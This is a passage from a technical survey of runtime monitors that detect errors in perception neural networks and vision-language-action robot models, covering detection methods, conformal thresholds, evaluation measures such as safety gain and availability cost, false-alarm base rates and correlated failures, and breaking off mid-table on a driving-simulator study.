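An ODD monitor fails when a condition matters but no sensor reports it. The full ODD in this example also requires clear daylight and a completely visible runway. The image collection that Dario and colleagues used has no weather records, so their monitor checks only whether the aircraft is inside the cone, and an aircraft there in thick fog would pass.

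A network's stated domain can also differ from the data collected to train it. Of the 12,212 training images in the collection, 4,344 were taken from outside the cone. Dario and colleagues removed them before training. Otherwise, the network would have learned partly from approaches that its monitor would reject.

### Comparing the image with the training images

Dario and colleagues' OOD monitor would have a chance of noticing the fog. It reduces each image to a few simple statistics:

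1. For every training image, compute the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy and the amount of edges.
2. Fit a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to the values of each property.
3. Set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1 per cent.
4. In operation, compute the same four numbers for each new image and reject it if any of them is outside its limits.

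Entropy measures how varied the image is. If *p*ₖ is the share of pixels at brightness level *k*, a common definition is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 brightness levels equally has an entropy of 8. Fog narrows the range of greys and blurs outlines, so it tends to lower both the entropy and the number of edges.

The method needs only the training images and little computing, but its limits reject some ordinary images. If the limits on each of the four statistics exclude 1 per cent of the training images, together they exclude up to 4 per cent. The greater weakness is that a dog on the road barely changes any of these statistics. Ferreira and colleagues find that such methods are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in weather or light, but poor at detecting new kinds of object.

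An *autoencoder* can respond to more of the image's content. It is a second neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. After training on the same images as the perception network, it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor rejects images with a large rebuilding error. Ferreira and colleagues caution that two networks can learn different things from the same data. The perception network may therefore misread an image that the autoencoder rebuilds perfectly.

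### Confidence and energy scores

The cheapest OMS monitors use numbers that the network produces anyway. Its last layer gives each category a raw score, called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits *z* into scores that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

The monitor rejects the output if the highest softmax score is below a threshold. If the logits for road, grass and tree are 6, 2 and 1, the softmax score for road is 0.976, which looks very confident. But logits of 16, 12 and 11 give the same score, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

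An *energy score* keeps the information that softmax discards. In the form that Guérin and colleagues use, it is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator:

*E* = ln Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

This gives scores of 6.02 and 16.02. If familiar images usually score around 15, a score of 6 means the network responded unusually weakly, so the monitor rejects the image.

Cheng and colleagues show that softmax scores can be misleading. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It gave about 4,000 of them a score between 0.95 and 1 for some digit. *Temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a constant before applying softmax, reduced the problem. With a constant of 3, the score of 0.976 for road in the example above drops to 0.69, though road still has the highest score. The same constant and a threshold of 0.6 filtered out a large part of the clothing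 pictures while keeping performance on digits.

These monitors add almost no computing time, but someone has to choose the threshold. *Monitizer* (2024), a toolkit with 19 published monitors, was built partly because most out-of-distribution monitors have several settings like this to tune.

Temperature scaling and energy scores do not remove the main weakness, which is that a network can respond strongly to something it has never learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. When they set each monitor's threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the logit-based monitors also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

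Li and colleagues also object that confidence is low on many familiar images, such as those showing several objects that could each be the right label. An OOD detector that flags these images raises false alarms. The objection is weaker for an error monitor, because the network is more likely to mislabel ambiguous images. Even so, Ferreira and colleagues report that confidence-based methods seem to perform worse at detecting errors than at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

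### Distances between features

A network's later layers summarize the image as a few hundred or a few thousand neuron values, called *features*. A monitor can record the features of the training images and reject an input whose features are far from those recorded.

With a single neuron, it can subtract the average training value and divide by the standard deviation, then reject anything more than three standard deviations away. Checking each neuron separately misses odd combinations, however. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of how neurons vary together. For a feature vector *v*, a training average *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which records those joint variations, it is

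*D*² = (*v* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*v* − *μ*)

Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The values (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass when each neuron is checked separately. The Mahalanobis distance is an unremarkable 2.1 for (2, 2) but 8.9 for (2, −2). The second distance is larger because one neuron was hardly ever high while the other was low in the training data. For a network with several categories, a common version computes the distance to each category's average and takes the smallest.

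This method needs one pass through the training data and no examples of failure. In operation, it performs about a million multiplications for 1,000 features, far fewer than a typical perception network performs.

The Mahalanobis distance fails to detect a new object when the network has not learned features that separate it from the old ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect pictures of dogs. The chance that a random dog picture scored as more unusual than a random picture of a familiar class was 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, so it gave the two animals much the same features. A street network trained without a category for dogs could likewise give a dog the features of a familiar object.

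Features unrelated to the difference also add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the combinations, and those chosen for one collection made detection worse on others. An engineer who doesn't know what will appear on the road therefore can't choose them in advance.

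### Activation patterns and boxes

Other monitors record which combinations of neuron values occurred in training, without assuming that the values follow a bell curve. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, reduces each neuron to a single bit, 1 if it is active and 0 if it is not. The monitor stores every pattern that occurred in training. In operation, it counts the positions in which the new pattern differs from the closest stored one (the *Hamming distance*) and raises a warning if the count is too high. If the new pattern is 10110 and the closest stored pattern is 10010, the distance is 1. Storing the patterns can take a lot of memory. In one comparison, a monitor of this type ran out of memory on an 8 GB laptop while processing a layer of 84 neurons.

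*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) proposes a monitor that stores only ranges of neuron values. The algorithm runs the training images through the network, keeps those the network classifies correctly, and records each neuron's lowest and highest value for each category. The ranges for a category form a box. In operation, the monitor accepts an output only if the neuron values are inside the box for the category the network chose.

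Henzinger and colleagues give an example with two neurons and nine training points. If the two categories are called road and grass, the points are:

- **Road:** (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48)
- **Grass:** (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

The road box therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for one neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the other. The grass box runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. Four new inputs, all of which the network labels as road, would fare as follows:

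| Neuron values | Position | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.49) | Inside the road box, close to training points | Accept |
| (0.20, 0.40) | Outside both boxes | Reject |
| (0.02, 0.30) | Inside the grass box only | Reject |
| (0.31, 0.50) | Inside the road box, in a corner with no training points | Accept |

The monitor can accept an unfamiliar object, as it does with the corner point, because a box includes empty space between the training points. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this space by sorting each category's points into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. If (0.30, 0.45) formed its own cluster, the box around the other three road points would cover only 0.38–0.52 by 0.48–0.51, about a third of the original area, and the monitor would reject the corner point. It would also reject more real road, so a developer with too little training data may have to enlarge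 the boxes instead.

A box needs only two stored numbers per neuron, and the check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop. Guérin and colleagues found that one network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images and that such images tend to be outliers, which stretch the boxes. Leaving them out raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent on average across 54 test combinations, and barely changed the share of alarms that were correct.

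Boxes can also make mathematical proofs about a large network easier. Cheng and colleagues describe a method in which engineers prove that no combination of values inside the box leads the remaining layers to an unsafe output. The proof can leave out the image and the earlier layers because the monitor checks during operation that the values are inside the box. This works for outputs that are unsafe in themselves, such as an extreme steering angle, but it does not help with a missed pedestrian, because "no pedestrian" is a safe output when the road is empty.

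### Repeated runs and ensembles

If several networks disagree about an image, at least one is wrong. A monitor can therefore compare the outputs of an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained separately for the same task, and reject any image on which the outputs differ too much.

*Monte Carlo dropout* imitates this with a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. The monitor keeps dropout on during operation, runs the same image through the network several times, and measures how much the answers vary.

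Both methods can separate two sources of doubt. The entropy of a set of softmax scores, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is high when the scores are spread out. The entropy of the average answer then splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the answers + disagreement

Suppose one run of the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to road and 0.1 to grass, and another run does the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each, which has an entropy of 0.693. The two separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.325. The remaining 0.368 comes from disagreement between the runs, which suggests that the network has not learned this kind of image. If both runs had given 0.5 and 0.5, the total entropy would be the same, but the disagreement would be zero. The image would then be ambiguous, and more training data might not help.

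Running a network many times is slow. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, 30 runs in sequence take 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 12 metres. An ensemble can run in parallel, but it needs several times the training, memory and processing power of a single network. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) write in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that ensembles have repeatedly been reported to perform strongly.

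The members of an ensemble can still agree on a wrong answer, especially if they all learned from the same incomplete data. Li and colleagues add that disagreement shrinks as familiar training data grows, because the data leave less room for networks to differ. For example, networks trained on unlimited pictures of cats and trucks would stop disagreeing, even when shown a dog. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods with provably accurate uncertainty are too slow for real-time use, and that the faster approximations are either still too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

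### What conformal prediction guarantees

Most of these monitors need a threshold, and *conformal prediction* is a method of choosing one that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a developer wants a monitor to raise a false alarm on no more than 5 per cent of successful runs:

1. Record 99 successful runs that played no part in building the network or the monitor, and note the highest alarm score in each.
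2. Sort the 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the threshold.
3. In operation, raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, which has a probability of 5 per cent. In general, with *n* recorded runs and a permitted error rate *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, and

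P(new score ≤ threshold) ≥ 1 − *α*

The proof holds for any network and any distribution, provided the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. Video frames from one drive are usually not exchangeable, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the calculation treats each whole run as one unit.

The same reasoning can produce a set of possible labels. The score is then 1 minus the softmax score of the correct label. If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every label whose softmax score is at least 0.3. For a patch of ground with softmax scores of 0.45 for road, 0.48 for grass and 0.07 for tree, the set contains road and grass. The network alone would have output grass, but a drone's monitor could block the landing because road is still possible. On average, at least 95 per cent of such sets contain the correct label.

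The guarantee holds on average across all inputs, over repeated draws of both the recorded data and the new input. It does not hold separately for each image or type of weather. If 10 per cent of images are foggy, a monitor could include the correct label 97 per cent of the time in clear weather and only 77 per cent of the time in fog, and still meet its 95 per cent target.

The guarantee also covers only the error rate that the developer calibrated. The three steps above limit false alarms but not missed failures, so even a monitor that assigned random scores would meet the guarantee.

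The guarantee fails when conditions change because a new run is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the recorded runs. Suppose all 99 runs took place in clear weather and fog raises the alarm scores. A new run in fog is then much more likely to rank near the top, and the monitor may reject 40 per cent of successful runs instead of 5. The error is more dangerous with label sets, because fog can lower the softmax score of a correct label such as "road", so that the set omits it far more than 5 per cent of the time. Developers could not detect either problem from the clear-weather data. They can recalibrate on foggy runs, but they can do this only for conditions they have thought to record.

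### Consistency over time and between sensors

Physical objects do not vanish or turn into other objects. A consistency monitor checks the network's outputs against such facts, without needing access to the network's internals. It might raise an alarm when a pedestrian disappears between frames or when an object's label keeps changing, as the pedestrian's label did in Tempe.

Rahman and colleagues describe a monitor that uses two cameras mounted side by side. An object's position shifts between the two images by *fB*/*Z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras and *Z* is the distance to the object. The monitor uses this relation to predict where an object found in one image should appear in the other, and treats the lack of a match as a possible missed object.

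The same formula could reveal the wrong distance in the following-distance example. With *f* = 1,000 and *B* = 0.5 metres, a car at 50 metres should shift by 10 pixels. If it is really at 35 metres, it shifts by about 14, and the monitor can detect the difference. Rahman and colleagues also describe a system that uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to find the edges of the road and compares them with the road area that the camera network marked.

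Such checks need expert knowledge more than training data, and often an additional sensor. The amount of computation they need depends on the scene. Cheng and colleagues report that PerceMon, a tool for checking rules about objects in video, slows down rapidly as the number of objects in a frame increases.

Checks that compare successive frames delay the alarm. If a network processes ten frames a second and the monitor waits for five inconsistent frames, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 metres before the alarm. Raising the alarm after one inconsistent frame would be faster but would cause more false alarms, because pedestrians can disappear from view behind parked vans.

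A consistent error passes these checks. If the network misses a pedestrian in every frame, the monitor has no change to detect. Two cameras can also fail together in glare or fog, so a sensor that works on a different principle provides stronger evidence than a second camera.

### Failure detectors for vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", directly into robot movements. It produces no list of recognised objects that a separate monitor could check, and a failure may develop over several seconds. Detectors from 2026 adapt the methods above to VLAs.

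*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a Mahalanobis distance on the VLA's last-layer features with a check that its successive plans agree. A VLA typically plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again, so the unused end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. The monitor measures how far apart the two plans place the robot's hand and divides this by the range of the planned movement. A 3-centimetre mismatch scores 0.1 during a 30-centimetre sweep, but 1 during a 3-centimetre adjustment.

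Robots sometimes change their plans for good reasons, so the monitor averages the score over time, with 90 per cent of each new value coming from the previous one. This suppresses brief mismatches but delays the alarm. If the mismatch jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average takes seven planning rounds to pass 0.5. The feature distance needs no averaging and can react sooner.

The detector needs no examples of failure, sets its thresholds by conformal prediction and adds very little computing time. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on six real tasks with two VLAs, and scored it on both catching failures and avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect. On a task with blocks, the consistency check alone scored 0.95 with one of the VLAs, the feature distance 0.73 and the combination 0.81. On a task with a drawer and the other VLA, the scores were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91. The combination was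 not always best, but it was more dependable across tasks than either part. It scored only 0.63 on a task with cups with one of the VLAs.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, take the opposite approach and train a small network on recorded failures. Their detector, VLA-TuG, reads the VLA's internal values at each step and outputs a failure score. People marked when each failed attempt went wrong, and the researchers discarded everything after that moment so that the detector would learn what happens before a robot drops a cup, not what a dropped cup looks like. This improved early detection on new tasks by up to 30 per cent over the best earlier trained detector. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help a system choose a suitable fallback.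 It takes less than a millisecond per step but needs many labelled failures for training. The team released 3,180 annotated attempts.

Podolinsky and colleagues also address the one-sided guarantee of most conformal detectors. They choose a threshold for which, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

false-alarm rate ≤ *α* and early-detection rate ≥ *β*

Early detection means that the alarm comes no later than the failure, and *δ* allows for the chance that the calibration data were unrepresentative. When VLA-TuG certified a threshold under the conditions of its calibration, both limits held every time. On tasks absent from the calibration data, the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for earlier detectors. This is a large improvement, but the limit still failed in at least 14 per cent of cases, so it is no longer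 guaranteed when conditions change, as expected from the ranking argument.

### Combining monitors

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys published methods and concludes that no single monitor covers every type of failure. Checks on the image miss subtle changes, checks inside the network can require a lot of computation, and checks on the output have difficulty detecting errors the network makes with high confidence. Dario and colleagues run their three monitors in sequence, so that an image outside the operational design domain (ODD) never reaches the network.

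Combining checks helps only if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues found that adding a confidence score to a Mahalanobis distance improved detection of unfamiliar textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on two other image collections. Both scores depend on the same network features, so if the network maps an image of a dog to the features of a cat, neither score can reveal the error. Satellite navigation positions and lidar distances do not depend on those features.

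Each additional monitor also raises its own false alarms. Three monitors that each reject 5 per cent of correct outputs together reject between 5 and 15 per cent, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

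## How much safety do monitors add, and at what cost in false alarms?

A monitor that rejects every output lets no error through, but it also stops the machine from doing its job. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes this extreme case. Evaluating a monitor therefore requires measuring both the errors it catches and the correct outputs it rejects.

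### What the usual detection scores leave out

The most common measure of a monitor's performance is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen error receives a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out.

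Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, compared several monitors that predict whether a network has missed a vehicle or a person in a street image. With one network, the monitor with the best AUROC (0.912) missed 21 per cent of the images that contained an error, while another with an AUROC of 0.891 missed only 6 per cent. Keser and Knoll still prefer the first because it is better at separating images with errors from those without across all thresholds. The first monitor might well have missed fewer errors with a different threshold, but we can't tell that from its AUROC.

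Another common score, the false positive rate at 95 per cent recall, does fix a threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* sets the threshold so that the monitor catches at least 95 per cent of anomalies, then measures the share of normal inputs it rejects. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same name for the share of unfamiliar inputs that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. A score of 20 per cent can therefore mean that a monitor raises false alarms on a fifth of normal inputs or that it misses a fifth of anomalies.

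Neither score depends on how often the network fails in use, or on what happens to the machine after an alarm.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* proposes three measures that do depend on the network's own errors. In their simplest form, each is a share of all *n* test inputs:

- **Safety gain** = (inputs that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects) / *n*
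- **Residual hazard** = (inputs that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts) / *n*
- **Availability cost** = (inputs that the network gets right and the monitor rejects) / *n*

Suppose a network misreads 200 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 120 of those and 80 that the network read correctly. The safety gain is 0.12, the residual hazard 0.08 and the availability cost 0.08. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, here 0.2. The monitor's recall is the safety gain divided by the error rate, or 60 per cent. Its false positive rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct outputs, or 10 per cent.

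This simple count treats all errors as equally dangerous. For a car, mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit is much worse than mistaking a 30 limit for a 20. The general form of the measures replaces the counts with two scores for what happens after each output: *S* for safety and *M* for progress with the task. With E for the average over all inputs,

safety gain = E[*S*(with monitor) − *S*(without monitor)]

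residual hazard = E[*S*(perfect network) − *S*(with monitor)]

availability cost = E[*M*(without monitor) − *M*(with monitor)]

Unlike the simple count, this form of the safety gain can show that a monitor has made things worse. It can be negative, for instance, when a drone's monitor rejects the only good landing place.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the simple form to measure the three monitors they had designed for a landing aircraft. They trained the perception network, a small, fast object detector called YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, each showing one runway.

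The network had to draw a box around the runway. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the area the two covered together, which is stricter than the usual 50 per cent. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box in the wrong place. By this standard the network failed on 20.2 per cent of the images, or about 447.

The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the permitted approach cone, the OOD monitor checked four image statistics, and the OMS monitor checked the network's internal features against ranges recorded in training. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

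| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
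| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105. They rejected about 900 images to do so, and the network's output was correct for about three quarters of those.

The result looks even weaker when compared with random rejection. Rejecting the same 40.8 per cent of images at random would have caught 40.8 per cent of the errors and left a residual hazard of 0.120. The three monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images they accepted, only slightly below the original 20.2 per cent.

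Most of the monitors' ability to pick out the network's errors came from the OMS monitor. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108, so the network had been wrong on about 18 per cent of the extra images rejected. It was wrong equally often on all the images the other two monitors had accepted, so on these clean images the OOD monitor did no better than rejecting at random.

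The ODD monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the cone, even when the network reads them correctly, because nobody has shown that the network works there. About a fifth of the test images came from outside the cone. An aircraft on a normal approach would spend less time there, so the monitor would reject fewer images that the network reads correctly.

Dario and colleagues also damaged the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity each, which the ODD monitor could not detect because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. These are some of the results, converted into shares of the network's errors and of its correct outputs:

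| Damage to the images | Images the network misread | Errors the OOD monitor caught | Correct outputs the OOD monitor rejected | Errors the OMS monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

Under heavy noise, the OOD monitor caught every error because it rejected every image. In heavy fog it rejected nearly every image, although the network could still read 71 per cent of them. Dario and colleagues accept these rejections because such conditions are rare. That is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to land, but fog may be when it needs the system most. Medium blur had little effect on the four statistics, and even together with the OMS monitor, the OOD monitor missed 71 per cent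 of the errors.

The OMS monitor failed under noise because it depends on values inside the network, which noise also disturbs. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out damaged images first and using the OMS monitor on the rest. They conclude that together the monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical systems.

### From rejected images to prevented accidents

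Counting images can also give a misleading idea of what a monitor does for a moving machine. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* shows this with a simulated car whose emergency brake relies on a pedestrian detector. The researchers ran 53 simulations of a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, with faults such as smoke, rain, sun flare and missing patches of image. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or an object appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

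Without the monitor, 15 per cent of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents, and it cut the time that the car spent moving by 80 per cent. Its frame-by-frame scores looked good despite this, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065.

The two availability figures differ so much because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, and an availability cost of 0.065 means an average of about 14 false alarms in a run of 220 frames. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so 80 per cent overstates the loss. But the simulated car also stopped instantly, which made the monitor look better at preventing accidents than it would be on a road. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

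An alarm also needs a response that works. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RESCUE*, using simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. They saved the state of the simulation every few steps, then tried different responses many times from each saved moment. One model failed at 66 of 481 task variants. Only 14 of those failures included a moment from which carrying on gave an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when they added a scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, let go of the object if necessary, pulled back and tried again. In the other 32, neither response would have given an even chance of success, even with a perfectly timed alarm.

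The robot can also stop and start the task afresh. This saves time if the attempt was going to fail and wastes time if it was going to succeed. If a share *p* of attempts fail, stopping pays off only while the false-alarm rate on successful attempts stays below

*f** = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (share of failures caught × time saved per caught failure) / (time lost per false alarm)

If one attempt in ten fails, the monitor catches every failure, an early stop saves 15 seconds and a false alarm wastes 75, then the monitor saves time overall only if it raises false alarms on fewer than 2.2 per cent of successful attempts (1/9 × 15/75). In the simulations, this limit was only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately. The real monitors scored better on conventional measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms did not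 save time over never intervening in any of 15 comparisons.

These losses are measured in time, but the same formula works if they are measured in harm. Avoiding a missed failure that could injure someone would justify many more false alarms. The result also depends heavily on *p*, which is very small for a network good enough to drive a car.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a network misreads 1 frame in 1,000, and its monitor catches 95 per cent of errors and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of correct frames. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are errors, of which the monitor catches 95. It also rejects 4,995 of the 99,900 correct frames. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, are real. In general, for an error rate *p*, a recall *r* and a false positive rate *q*,

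P(error | alarm) = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

At ten frames a second, this monitor raises 30 alarms a minute. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent for half of the alarms to be real. If the car braked at every alarm, it would brake needlessly 53 times for each error caught. That would be worthwhile only if the average error did more than 53 times as much harm as braking needlessly once.

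Overlooking this is called the *base-rate fallacy*. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described its effect on systems that detect computer intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the problem persists and that most detectors based on machine learning still raise false alarms on roughly 1 in 100 harmless events.

Tests can understate the share of a monitor's alarms that are false, because networks usually make errors far more often in tests than in normal operation. In the runway experiment, the network misread a fifth of the images, and about one rejection in four was justified. If it had misread only 1 image in 1,000 and the three monitors had kept the same recall and false positive rate, about one rejection in 800 would have been justified.

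Combining frames helps when false alarms are brief and real errors last longer. If the monitor in the example acts only after three alarms in a row, and the frames are independent, the false-alarm rate drops from 0.05 to 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The monitor still catches 0.95³, or 86 per cent, of errors that last for three frames. If 1 sequence in 1,000 contains such an error, 87 per cent of the alarms are now real.

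Neighbouring frames are not independent, however, because a low sun or an unusual lorry that sets off a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. If each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2 per cent. Fewer than 3 per cent of alarms would then be real, barely more than with single frames. Misses persist in the same way, so a monitor that overlooks one kind of pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames may be overlooking the same pedestrians every time.

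In *LSRE* (2025), a temporal filter cut a driving monitor's false alarms from 8.29 to 0.98 per cent of frames in 30 minutes of simulated normal driving. At ten frames a second, that would still leave false alarms on about 350 frames an hour. The 30 minutes contained no dangerous events, so the test could not measure how many real alarms the filter would delay or suppress.

A false-alarm rate also means little without its unit. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests alarms meant to predict when a driver will switch off the automation. At one threshold, the alarms caught 57 per cent of 308 events, and the false-alarm rate was 5.3 per cent per short interval but 10.0 per cent per window of several intervals. A driver would notice the number of false alarms per hour of driving, which neither false-alarm rate measures.

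*BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting handovers between drivers and automation, counts false alarms by the hour. At one false alarm per hour, the models caught between 0 and 28 per cent of handovers, depending on the model and the type of handover. Predicting handovers is a different task from catching a network's errors, but the result illustrates how demanding an hourly limit can be.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where a needless pull-up interrupts a mission, with lift doors, which must almost never miss a person but may reopen needlessly because people can nearly always take the stairs. For cars, ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise without any component breaking down, treats needless emergency braking as a hazard because the car behind may not stop in time. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025),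 in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain the standard's example of a limit, which is that an automatic brake must not cause unintended braking more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. A monitor that rejects 5 per cent of frames could not trigger the brake directly without exceeding that limit.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

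Suppose a network fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and its monitor misses 1 failure in 100. Multiplying the two gives one undetected failure in a million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's miss rate applies to the moments when this network fails:

rate of undetected failures = rate of network failures × P(monitor misses | network fails)

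If the glare that makes the network fail also impairs the monitor, and the monitor then misses half of the failures, the rate of missed failures is 10⁻⁴ × 0.5, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 50 times the original estimate. Even if only a tenth of the network's failures share a cause with the monitor's, and the monitor misses half of those and 1 per cent of the rest, the rate is 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly six times the original estimate.

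The multiplication comes from *fault tree analysis*, a standard method that breaks an accident down into the events that could cause it. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the method requires the basic events to be independent, and proposes a model that can represent shared causes. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires developers to establish sufficient independence between the network and its monitor, analyse the failures that could affect both, and remove the underlying causes.

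It is difficult to make two neural networks fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports correlated errors between simple networks that process the same sensor's data. The researchers also tested networks on views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, and concluded that even different data sources do not guarantee independence. They caution that these preliminary results do not carry over directly to a camera paired with lidar or radar, because those sensors' data differ much more than the views of the digits.

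Different sensors can still share a fault that lies outside them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays frames before the system combines them, and a calibration error that shifts the position of objects while every sensor appears healthy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different kinds of sensor can reduce the shared causes of poor performance but not eliminate them.

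Sometimes monitors' misses overlap only slightly more than chance would predict. On clean images, the three runway monitors individually missed 77, 80 and 80 per cent of the network's errors. Together they missed 52 per cent, compared with the 49 per cent expected if their misses were independent. But this comparison measures only how the monitors overlap with one another. Their individual miss rates, which are very high, were correctly measured on images that the network misread.

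The monitor's miss rate can also change when the network does. For this reason, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli call the simple multiplication "illusory" in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They tested it in a driving simulator with a neural network that steered from camera images and a conventional monitor that used lidar to trigger emergency braking.

They saved five versions of the network as it learned and ran each one through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed every run with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before the crash, and recorded the share of crashes it prevented, called its *coverage*. These are the results for two versions in normal traffic:

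| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
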